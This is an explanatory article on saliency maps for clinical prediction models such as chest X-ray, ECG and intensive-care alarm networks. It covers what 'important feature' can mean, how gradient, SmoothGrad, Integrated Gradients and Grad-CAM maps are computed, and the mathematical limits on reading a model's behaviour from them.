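# Saliency maps of clinical prediction models and what their highlighted features show

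## Clinical prediction models and what "important feature" can mean

A clinical prediction model takes measurements from one patient and estimates the probability of a health outcome. Doctors used such models long before neural networks. The Framingham risk score, for example, estimates a person's risk of heart disease from a few factors such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and anyone can see how much each factor adds. Many newer models are neural networks with thousands of inputs, and nobody can see how they reach a prediction in that way. A saliency map is a common attempt to show which inputs matter. It gives each part of the input a number for how much that part matters to the prediction and displays the numbers as colors, so that a chest X-ray appears with, say, a red patch over one lung. What a doctor may conclude from the patch depends on what "matters" means, and people use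 the word for several different claims.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, distinguishes two kinds of model. Diagnostic models estimate whether a patient has a condition now, and prognostic models estimate whether something will happen later. Both kinds mostly support decisions, such as whether to refer a patient for further tests or start a treatment.

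### From input features to a probability

A diagnostic model for chest X-rays takes the brightness of every pixel as input and returns a probability for each of several findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Each item of a model's input is called an input feature. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has about 50,000 of them.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) model takes voltages as input. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared EchoNext, which analyzes routine ECGs to find patients who should have an ultrasound scan of the heart (NewYork-Presbyterian, 2026). Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested a related, publicly released model, EchoNext-Mini, in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. EchoNext-Mini takes a ten-second recording from 12 leads, each read 250 times a second,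 for a total of 30,000 readings, plus seven ordinary values such as age and heart rate. It outputs a probability for each of eleven heart conditions and for having at least one of them.

In *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019) used records from a hospital in Bern to build circEWS, an alarm system for intensive care. Every five minutes, it uses 112 variables, including blood pressure, laboratory results and drug doses, to estimate whether a patient's circulation will fail within the next eight hours. The model is a large collection of decision trees, but Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, later trained a neural network on data from the same unit for nearly the same task.

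A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input features by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results. The last layer produces a score (also called the logit) for each outcome, which can be any positive or negative number. A fixed S-shaped curve converts the score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88%, and −2 becomes 12%. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with what happened to many past patients and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This procedure does not favor the features a doctor would use, so the network can come to rely on any pattern that lowers the error.

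The resulting probability also may not match the patient's true risk. In the 45,878 patients Otabor's team studied, EchoNext-Mini gave an average probability of 40% for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, when 5% of the patients had it. It still ranked patients reasonably well. Given one patient with the condition and one without, it gave the higher probability to the one who had it 78% of the time. Otabor and colleagues largely corrected the probabilities by adding a constant to every score for a given condition. Adding a constant doesn't change how fast the score responds to a feature or the difference between two scores, so a saliency map computed from the score would look the same before and after the correction. A doctor could not tell from the map whether the probabilities were too high.

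### What a saliency map is and who wants one

An attribution is the number a method assigns to one input feature as its importance for one prediction. A saliency map shows all the attributions for one input. For an X-ray, it is a heat map laid over the image. For Yadav and Subbian's intensive-care network, it is a grid with a row for each of 231 variables and a column for each of the 2,016 five-minute steps in a week, for a total of 465,696 cells.

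Developers want saliency maps partly to catch shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, most of the pneumonia cases in a training set might come from one hospital that stamps its X-rays with a particular marker. A network can then do well on that data by detecting the marker, but this won't work at a hospital that uses a different one. If a map highlights the marker, the developer can investigate whether the network relies on it.

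Clinicians are asked to act on a model's output without being given the reasons for it. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (2026) argues that clinicians cannot readily understand why a deep network classifies an ECG as positive, and that this limits trust and adoption.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices treats transparency and explainability as important to showing that a device is safe and effective, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). US law also exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can "independently review the basis for recommendations" and need not rely primarily on the software, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The X-ray model could not use this exemption because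 another condition, listed in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, rules out software that analyzes medical images. The intensive-care alarm would also have trouble qualifying, because the FDA will consider how urgent a decision is when it judges whether a clinician can really review the basis for it, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

A heat map looks like a cheap way to supply that basis. Whether it does depends on which of the following claims it supports.

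### Five things "lactate is important" can mean

Lactate builds up in the blood when, among other reasons, tissues get too little oxygen. Hyland and colleagues count a patient as being in circulatory failure when lactate is at least 2 mmol/L and, in addition, either the mean arterial pressure is 65 mmHg or lower or the patient is receiving drugs to support blood pressure or the heart. Imagine a patient with a lactate of 4, a pressure of 75 and no such drugs. She is not in circulatory failure. The model gives her a high risk, the lactate cell on her map is bright red, and someone at the bedside remarks that lactate is important here. That could mean any of these:

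1. **Sensitivity.** The score would change if her lactate value were slightly different.
2. **Contribution.** The score is higher with her lactate at 4 than it would be with lactate at some baseline, such as a normal value of 1.
3. **Information.** Lactate helps to tell which patients will go into circulatory failure.
4. **Cause.** High lactate helps to bring circulatory failure about, so lowering it would prevent some cases.
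5. **Relevance to care.** Her lactate value should affect what the doctor does next.

No claim on the list guarantees the next. Sensitivity and contribution are properties of the model, while whether lactate is informative or a cause depends on the patients, regardless of any model. Relevance depends on both the patients and the doctor's options.

A score can be sensitive to a feature that contributes nothing to it, because contribution is always measured against a baseline. If a patient's lactate is 4 today and the baseline is their lactate six hours ago, which was also 4, then today's value contributes nothing, however steeply the score rises around 4. The reverse also happens. If the score climbs as lactate goes from 1 to 3 and then stays flat, a small change at 4 has no effect, although a lactate of 4 has raised the score a great deal compared with a lactate of 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026),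 in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual baselines, which include an input of all zeros, the population average and a random draw from the training data. An input of all zeros would mean a lactate that no living patient has, unless the developers had rescaled the data so that zero stands for the average. The survey concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort, and that a heat map means little unless its makers report them.

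A feature can contribute to a model's score without being informative about the patient's outcome. Even an untrained network with random weights outputs a score, and lactate contributes to it. A trained network does better, but it can still rely on a pattern in the lactate data that does not hold for other patients. For example, circEWS uses how often staff measured lactate as a feature. Doctors tend to repeat the test when they are worried, so the frequency could be a shortcut that predicts deterioration in Bern but works much less well in a hospital that measures lactate on a fixed schedule.

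A feature can predict the recorded label without reflecting the patient's condition. Neurosurgical patients can have raised lactate because of a local shortage of blood in the brain, and doctors often keep their blood pressure high on purpose. Hyland and colleagues point out that such patients can meet the definition of circulatory failure without being in shock. Lactate may therefore predict their recorded label well while indicating little about the state of their circulation. In this group, 8% of alarms were followed by a recorded failure, compared with 30% in other patients, but the study does not isolate how much lactate contributed to the difference.

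The size of a feature's contribution also doesn't measure how much information would be lost without it. The circEWS team ranked variables by their average contribution, and lactate came first and mean arterial pressure second. They then removed the top 20 variables one at a time, and only removing lactate made the predictions noticeably worse. Mean arterial pressure is part of the definition of the outcome, yet removing it had no noticeable effect, presumably because the remaining systolic and diastolic pressures carry much the same information.

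A feature can help predict an outcome without causing it. Lactate, for example, is largely a product of failing circulation. A drug that cleared lactate from the blood and did nothing else would leave the tissues as short of oxygen as before. It would still "prevent" circulatory failure in the records, because a patient with a lactate below 2 no longer meets the definition. Some of lactate's predictive power comes from being part of that definition, and Hyland's team call it unsurprising that the variables in the definition rank highest. In other cases, a feature that doesn't cause the outcome can still predict it because a third factor, called a confounder, influences both. Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution methods, including all those based on gradients, do not measure a feature's causal effect even on the *prediction* without further assumptions about how the data arose. These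 methods are even further from measuring its causal effect on the patient.

Even if research showed that very high lactate itself weakens the heart, highlighting it might not help the doctor. She would still need a treatment that lowers it in time and does more good than harm. She may also have seen the value on the chart an hour ago, in which case she learns nothing new from the red cell. But lactate can be worth acting on without being a cause, since a doctor who sees a high value may look for bleeding or infection. Hyland and colleagues suggest that more frequent lactate tests would probably allow earlier warnings. That is a sensible hypothesis about care, but confirming it would take a study in which some patients had more tests.

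Developers often conflate these claims. *Causal-Transformer with Adaptive Mutation-Locking for Early Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury* (2026) reports unexpectedly high attributions for breathing rate and carbon dioxide in a kidney-injury model. Because failing kidneys let acid build up and the body responds by breathing faster, the paper credits the model with "a sophisticated systemic understanding" of the process. The physiology is sound, but the attributions show at most that these variables contributed to the score. Patients with severe pneumonia or sepsis also breathe fast and often develop kidney injury, and a model that had learned only that association could produce the same map.

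### Faithfulness, localization and plausibility

Researchers judge maps by three standards. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on; a typical test alters the highlighted parts of the input and checks whether the output changes. Localization is how well a map overlaps the region that experts mark as diseased. Plausibility is how sensible the map looks to a clinician. Only faithfulness concerns the model's own behavior, which the sensitivity and contribution claims describe. If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful map will highlight that shortcut and therefore look wrong to a radiologist.

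A brain-scan study shows that the standards can give very different results. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to tell three types of tumor apart on MRI slices and made maps with Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse heat maps from a network's internal layers. The network classified about 95% of pituitary tumors correctly, but the hottest point of the map lay inside the tumor on only 7% of those slices, and only 3% of the map's total heat fell there. By localization, the maps were very poor. The team also deleted pixels from hottest to coolest and tracked the network's probability for the correct tumor type. Over the whole process, that probability averaged 0.07 for pituitary tumors, compared with 0.39 for gliomas and 0.69 for meningiomas. We would expect such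 a low average if the maps had found pixels the network needed.

So the network may have been using something other than the tumor. Earlier work on the same dataset had shown that tumor type can be predicted from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. But when the researchers started from a baseline image and restored the pixels the maps scored highest first, the pituitary maps did worst of the three. Perhaps this network gives "pituitary" a low probability for any badly damaged image, whichever pixels are missing, which would explain both results. Akter and colleagues do not claim to know whether the network used evidence outside the tumor.

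Plausibility is the easiest standard to meet and probably the one that persuades most people. *HeartBeatAI* (2026) calls its ECG model's Grad-CAM maps "visual proof" of the model's internal reasoning because the highlighted stretches line up with the QRS complex and the T wave, two prominent waves in each heartbeat. A map that simply marked large deflections would tend to highlight these waves too. *Artificial Intelligence for early detection of circulatory shock in ICU patients* (2026) reports that its model's most important variables largely match the clinical literature and, more cautiously, takes this as support for the model's physiological plausibility. Such a match is reassuring, but a model could still use well-known variables in the wrong way.

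The type of study needed depends on the claim. Researchers can investigate sensitivity and contribution through mathematical analysis and tests on trained networks, including experiments in which they plant an artificial cue and so know what the network has learned to use. They can measure localization by comparing maps with radiologists' markings. To find out whether a feature carries information, they can remove it and measure the loss in accuracy, or try the model on patients from other hospitals, which is also how audits expose shortcuts. Calculations on the network alone cannot show whether lactate causes circulatory failure, which requires trials or other causal studies of patients. Testing whether a map helps doctors requires an experiment in which some doctors see the map and others see only the prediction.

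## How a saliency map is computed

All the usual methods start from a trained network and one patient's input, and they leave the network's weights alone. Some measure the score's sensitivity to each feature, and others measure each feature's contribution relative to a baseline. A model with only two inputs is enough to show how far apart the answers can be. Suppose an intensive-care score depends on lactate (x₁) and heart rate (x₂):

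S = min(x₁, 1) + 0.5·x₂

Both inputs use a scale on which 0 is normal. For lactate, 0 stands for 1 mmol/L, 1 for 2.5 and 2 for 4. For heart rate, 0 stands for 80 beats a minute and 1 for 110. The term min(x₁, 1) is the smaller of x₁ and 1, so the score rises with lactate up to 2.5 mmol/L and does not change with further increases in lactate. A patient with a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 110 has inputs (2, 1), and her score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

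### The gradient and its smoothed version

The oldest method uses the gradient itself as the map:

attribution of feature i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Software computes this number for every pixel in one backward pass, using a procedure called backpropagation. It starts at the score and works back through the layers, multiplying the slopes at each layer. Training uses the same procedure to compute how the error changes with each weight.

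Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made such maps for photographs. They started with a linear score, in which each pixel has a fixed weight whose size measures the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient gives that function's weights. They took the gradient's absolute values and, for color images, kept the largest of the three color channels. They also expected the highlighted pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, a respectable result for a network trained without boxes. People have therefore read saliency maps as showing location from early on. Medical researchers soon took up the method, and *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence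 (XAI) Techniques* (Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman, 2024) lists uses on breast masses, children's elbow fractures and brain MRI.

For the patient at (2, 1), the gradient is (0, 0.5). A slightly different lactate would leave her score unchanged, so the map shows lactate as irrelevant, although it accounts for two-thirds of the score. This is called saturation, which occurs when a feature has moved the score as far as it can and the slope is zero. In an image, saturation might occur precisely at an unmistakable sign of disease, because making the sign slightly fainter would not change the network's output.

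A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. If the score is linear, the product is exactly how much the feature adds to the score compared with a value of zero. Multiplying by the input doesn't fix saturation, since our patient still gets (0, 0.5), and it can miss features whose values are at or near zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that if black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Similarly, air that has leaked out of a lung shows up as a dark area on a chest X-ray, so the product there will be close to zero however much the network relies on that area. The multiplication also copies edges from the image into the map, so some of the map's sharpness may come from the X-ray rather than the network.

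Plain gradient maps of images usually look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the slopes fluctuate from one point to the next in ways that mean little. They moved from one image to another so similar that a person could not tell them apart, and the gradient for a single pixel swung widely along the way, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

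SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) · Σ ∂S/∂xᵢ, with each gradient taken at x + noise

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little difference. The researchers judged this by eye because they considered how to measure a map's quality an unsolved problem.

Sarpong and Commey explain that if the signs are kept, the average is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's score averaged over the noise. Many versions average absolute values instead, which does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), another problem is that some noisy copies fall outside the valid range of inputs and add noise of their own to the map.

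Smoothing helps with saturation only if the noise moves some copies of the input to the part of the curve that still slopes. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never moves x₁ from 2 to below 1, so lactate's attribution stays at 0. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the copies fall below 1 and lactate's attribution rises to 0.16, but a few copies in a thousand then have a negative lactate, which is impossible.

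### Integrated Gradients and its baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation directly. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance each feature has traveled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

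Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. On the path from a baseline of normal values, (0, 0), to the patient's values, (2, 1), the slope for lactate is 1 during the first half and 0 during the second, so it averages 0.5. Lactate changes by 2, so its attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The slope for heart rate is 0.5 throughout and heart rate changes by 1, so its attribution is 0.5. The attributions add up to 1.5, the difference between the patient's score and the baseline's score of 0. They always add up to this difference, a property called completeness.

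Suppose the baseline is instead (1, 0), a lactate of 2.5 mmol/L with a normal heart rate. The score is flat in lactate from there on, so the attributions are (0, 0.5). The new baseline has a score of 1, so they again add up to the correct difference, 0.5. Changing only the baseline has turned lactate from the most important feature into an irrelevant one. Both answers are valid, because the first explains why her score is higher than a healthy person's, and the second why it is higher than that of someone whose lactate was already raised.

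Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. If it counts the slope at the bend as zero, ten points give lactate 0.8 instead of 1, and a hundred give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference in scores and using more points if they don't.

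Choosing a baseline is harder. For photographs, Sundararajan's team recommend an input that carries no signal and scores near zero, such as a black image. They used one for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The map was positive along the edges of lesions and negative inside them, and they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary.

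The baseline alone could produce this pattern, because some retinal lesions are darker than their surroundings. For example, suppose a score is the brightness of the tissue around a spot minus the brightness of the spot, and an image has a spot of 0.2 in tissue of 0.6. With a black baseline, the tissue gets +0.6 and the spot gets −0.2, so the lesion seems to count against the disease. With a healthy retina as the baseline, where brightness is 0.6 everywhere, the spot gets +0.4 and the tissue gets 0. It is unknown whether the real network works like this, but a negative patch on a map with a black baseline is weak evidence that the patch counts against the diagnosis.

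Other baselines have faults too. Sarpong and Commey note that the average of a dataset can be unlike any real input, and for a large collection of photographs it is a uniform gray. A heavily blurred copy of the image is another option. Averaging the attributions over many baselines drawn from the training data avoids dependence on a single odd one, but makes it harder to state briefly what the input is being compared with.

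Sundararajan and colleagues support Integrated Gradients with axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. One axiom is that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature must get some credit. They argued that the straight path is the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and it gives four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of methods. Choosing between attribution methods still involves some judgment. If a score is the smaller of two features and they go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first. Shapley values, which average over every order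 in which the features could be switched on, give each feature half. Sundararajan's team call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. How much a user can infer about the model's behavior from these numbers is a separate mathematical question.

Three older methods change the backward pass instead. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU (a unit that outputs zero when its sum is negative), which leaves a sharp picture of features that push the score up. DeepLIFT replaces each unit's slope with the change in its output from the baseline divided by the change in its input. For lactate, the output rises by 1 while the input rises by 2, so the ratio is 0.5 and the attribution is 1, as with Integrated Gradients from (0, 0). Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed,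 then repeats this down to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation can give different attributions for two networks that return the same output for every input.

### Grad-CAM

Most image networks in medicine are convolutional. Each layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly a pattern is present at each place. The grids get coarser from layer to layer while the patterns get more complex. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build their heat map from these grids, usually those of the last convolutional layer, and not from the pixels. For each feature map Aₖ, they average the gradient of the score over all positions to get one weight. Then they add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero:

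αₖ = average over all positions p of ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

Grad-CAM(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(p))

Two feature maps with four positions each show what gets lost:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient for map 1 (average 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gradient for map 2 (average −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
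| Weighted sum | 2 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The score depends on the first map only at the top left, but Grad-CAM colors both top positions equally because it applies the average gradient to the whole map. If the gradient at the top right were −4, the average would be zero and the first map would contribute nothing to the picture, although the score would depend strongly on two of its positions. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes multiplying the value at each position by its own gradient before adding the maps. This gives 8, 0, 0 and −3, with the highest value at the top left, where the score depends on the first map.

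How much information Grad-CAM loses by averaging gradients depends on the network. Many networks, including the standard ResNet-50 that Akter and colleagues used for brain tumors, average each of the last feature maps into a single number and then compute a linear score from these numbers. The gradient is then the same at every position of a map, so averaging it loses nothing at that layer. Averaging can lose a lot at earlier layers or in networks that end differently.

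At the bottom right, the second feature map lowers the score by 3, but Grad-CAM displays 0, the same as at the bottom left, where nothing happened. This loss of information affects every network. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because in a photograph they probably belong to other objects, such as a cat when the question is about a dog. They also found that keeping these values made localization worse. Their reasoning applies poorly to a question like "pneumonia or not?", because a radiologist may well want to know that the network counted a clear region of lung against pneumonia.

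The map is also coarse. A typical network shrinks an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If the X-ray covers 35 cm, a cell is 5 cm wide. A lung nodule 1 cm across is only about 6 pixels wide, much smaller than a cell. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the image and blends neighboring cells smoothly. This blending produces the shape of the resulting blob, even though the blob looks like a measurement. If a single cell is active, the part of the blob above half its maximum is 5 cm wide whether the nodule measures 3 mm or 3 cm. The cell's position also doesn't show exactly where the evidence is, because a unit in the last layer can respond to pixels well outside its own square.

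A larger input makes the last grid slightly finer. Akter's team used slices of 384 by 384 pixels, which makes that grid 12 by 12. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from those layers distinguish less well between classes.

### Attention maps for transformers

Vision transformers cut the image into patches, and in every layer each patch is updated with information from the others in proportions called attention weights. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared several ways of turning these weights into saliency maps for a breast MRI network. The simplest displays the weight the last layer gives each patch when it forms the summary used for classification. Attention rollout combines the weights of all layers to approximate how information travels from the patches to that summary. Neither method depends on the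 outcome being explained, so the maps for "malignant" and "no lesion" are identical. Gradient-weighted versions make the map specific to one class by multiplying the attention weights by the gradient of that class's score. In the breast MRI network, the two plain attention methods also worked on one slice at a time, so the team had to weight each slice by the attention it received in a second transformer.

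### Choices that change the picture

Naming the method does not fully determine the map. Two groups that both report "Grad-CAM" may have made different choices about any of the following, apart from the baseline, which Grad-CAM doesn't use:

- Which output to explain. Akter and colleagues mapped the class that the network predicted. Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, mapped the correct class, even where the network had chosen another. It also matters whether one uses the score or the probability. When classes compete, the probability of a glioma can rise because the score for a meningioma falls, so pixels that only bear on meningioma can appear on the glioma map.
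- Which baseline to start from, for the methods that need one.
- Which layer to use. Ozer's team also tried a method that merges maps from several layers.
- Whether to keep the sign. Absolute values hide whether a pixel supports or opposes the diagnosis. Smilkov and colleagues nevertheless got clearer maps with them on everyday photographs, where a ball may be darker or lighter than its background and the sign flips accordingly.
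- How much to smooth. SmoothGrad's averaging also works on top of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.
- How to turn numbers into colors. A few pixels often have such large gradients that the rest of the map looks black, so Smilkov's team cap values at the 99th percentile.

The last choice, how to display the map, can greatly change how it is read. If the display shows everything above half the maximum, the single active cell in the earlier X-ray example appears as a patch 5 cm wide. At 15% of the maximum, the threshold Selvaraju and colleagues used to draw boxes around objects, the patch is 8.5 cm wide. Many programs also scale each map to its own maximum, so a normal X-ray whose attributions are all tiny gets a bright red spot just like an X-ray with a large tumor.

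### Records and time series

The methods assign an attribution to each variable at each time in a patient's records. With Integrated Gradients, adding up a variable's attributions across all times gives its contribution over the whole stay, and adding up the attributions of all variables at one time gives the contribution of that time. Positive and negative values can cancel in these totals, so a variable with a total of zero may have had large effects in opposite directions.

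If staff measure lactate once and the software carries the result forward for four hours in five-minute steps, 48 cells hold the same measurement. Each cell may look unimportant, and only the sum of their saliency values shows what the test contributed. For many ECG networks, a Grad-CAM heat map shows when something mattered but not in which lead, because the network combines the 12 leads in its first layer. If such a network shortens the recording by a factor of 32, each cell of the heat map covers 0.13 seconds, which is longer than a normal QRS complex.

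*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects the choice of baseline with what it means for a feature to be missing. In hospital records, many values are missing because nobody did the test. Developers fill the gap with a number, such as the average of all patients, and often add a second input that is 1 if staff did the test and 0 if not. Suppose the filler for lactate is 2 mmol/L and the baseline is a normal value of 1. In the two-feature model, Integrated Gradients then gives lactate a contribution of 0.67, even though nobody measured it. To avoid this, the baseline for a missing value should contain the same filler and the same 0 as the patient's record, so that the difference and the attribution are both zero.

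If staff carried out a test, two sensible baselines for it are "not measured" and "measured and normal". Comparing with "not measured" captures the effect of both the result and the decision to order the test, and the effect of that decision can be large even if the result is normal. To isolate the effect of the result, the comparison should be with "measured and normal". This baseline is also safer to compute with, because a straight path from "not measured" to "measured" passes through inputs in which the test is half done, and the training data contain no such inputs.

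A clinician who gets an alarm usually already knows why the patient is in intensive care and wants to know what has changed. *Explaining an Increase in Predicted Risk for Clinical Alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this case. The model updates a patient's predicted risk as new records arrive. When the risk rises, the method attributes the increase, rather than the whole risk, to a small number of past inputs, so that a clinician facing a long list of new events can quickly decide whether to act. Hardt and colleagues adapted attribution methods for fixed inputs to a model that carries information forward in time, and experts assessed the resulting explanations.

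The simplest version of the idea uses the patient's earlier state as the baseline. If our patient was at (1, 0) this morning and is at (2, 1) now, her score has risen from 1 to 1.5, and the attributions (0, 0.5) assign the whole rise to her heart rate. Her lactate went from 2.5 to 4 in the same hours but added nothing to the score, which a doctor might find surprising and useful to know about this model.

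One could also compute a map against normal values at each of the two moments and subtract. That gives the same answer here, but not always. Sarpong and Commey use a score that multiplies two features, x₁ · x₂. Suppose x₁ is a drug the patient has taken since last week and x₂ is a laboratory value that rose today, so the values go from (1, 0) to (1, 1). With this morning's values as the baseline, the laboratory value is credited with the whole increase in the score. Subtracting the two maps credits half to each feature, although the drug has not changed. The first method shows the doctor what is new, while the second also highlights the drug, without which the new laboratory value would not have raised the score.

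## Mathematical limits on inferring a model's behavior from a map

### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose a risk score depends on a single feature x, which is 0 in a healthy person and 1 in the patient. One model is a straight line, f(x) = x. Another model, g, rises as 4x until x reaches 0.5 and then falls as 3 − 2x.

| Value of x | Score under f | Score under g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the patient) | 1 | 1 |
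| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 (the baseline) | 0 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients gives x an attribution of 1 in both models. For g, the slope is 4 on the first half of the path and −2 on the second half, which averages to 1. Yet if a treatment lowers x from 1 to 0.9, the score falls under f and rises under g. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether the score will rise or fall. Computing the attribution more precisely wouldn't help, because both values are already exact.

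A curve like g's could easily occur in medicine. If doctors treat the patients with the worst values most aggressively, those patients may do better than patients with moderately bad values, and a network trained on their records could learn the hump.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that every attribution method with two common properties, completeness and linearity, has this problem. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the patient's score minus the baseline's (or minus the average score, if there are many baselines). It is linear if, when a model's score is the sum of two other scores, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for those two scores. So if a model adds a curve for lactate to a curve for heart rate, lactate gets the attribution its own curve would get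 alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

In an additive model like this one, the two properties completely determine lactate's attribution. It equals the height of the lactate curve at the patient's value minus its height at the baseline, whatever the curve's shape in between. One can therefore give the curve any shape near the patient's value and still produce any attribution by changing the curve farther away.

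The argument depends on two conditions. The class of possible models must include the bent curves, as it easily does for neural networks but not for linear models. At least part of the baseline must also lie outside the range of values the question is about, because otherwise there is nowhere to bend the curve.

A user might ask a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether slightly lowering lactate lowers the score, and answer it with a rule that uses only the attributions. By the theorem, no such rule can do better than random guessing in the worst case. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of answering yes when the truth is yes, and its specificity is its chance of answering no when the truth is no. Each is measured on whichever model the rule does worst on. A user who ignores the map and says yes at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, which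 add up to 100%. Bilodeau and colleagues show that no rule based on these attributions can have a higher total. The rule "yes if the attribution is positive" is right about f and wrong about g, so its specificity is 0%.

The theorem describes what can be inferred from a map when all we know about the model is that it belongs to some rich class. It does not show that maps mislead people half the time in hospitals. If most trained networks behaved like f, the obvious rule would usually work, but we would need evidence other than the map to know that they did.

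A feature can also receive zero attribution even if the model depends on it. Along a path from x = 0 to x = 1, the score 4x(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 and then returns to 0, so x receives zero attribution although the score depends only on x. A developer looking for shortcuts could wrongly rule out such a feature.

Switching to another attribution method may not make a model's behavior much easier to infer. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which doesn't satisfy the completeness axiom, but that is no reason to think Grad-CAM maps are any better for inferring behavior.

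### What the gradient does tell

The plain gradient is not complete, and it does distinguish the two models. At the patient, it is 1 for f and −2 for g. These values correctly predict the effect of a small enough change in x but cannot be relied on for larger ones. Under g, lowering x slightly raises the score, but lowering it to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.8. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves more generally that, unless the model is itself simple, any simple approximation that fits it well around one patient fits it badly in some other neighborhood.

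How small is "small enough"? It can be extremely small. Take f and add a tiny ripple:

f(x) − 0.003 · sin(1000(x − 1))

This score never differs from f by more than 0.003, but its slope at the patient is 1 − 3 = −2, the same as g's, so its gradient is correct but useless in practice.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this into a general result, which they extended in a new version in November 2026. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the patient's own prediction had left possible. They prove that a gradient is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, even if its steepness is limited. They prove this by changing the function in a tiny region around the patient, which can produce any gradient (within the limit) without changing the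 predictions for the other patients in a sample.

Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. Suppose the slope at the patient is 1 and can change by at most 2 for each unit of x. Lowering x by 0.1 must lower the score by between 0.09 and 0.11. In the rippled model, the slope can change by 3,000 per unit, and the same calculation gives a range from a fall of about 15 to a rise of about 15. ReLU networks have kinks where the slope jumps, so strictly no such limit holds for them. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) also assumes a limit of this kind to prove that a baseline closer to the ideal one gives a tighter bound on the error of Integrated Gradients.

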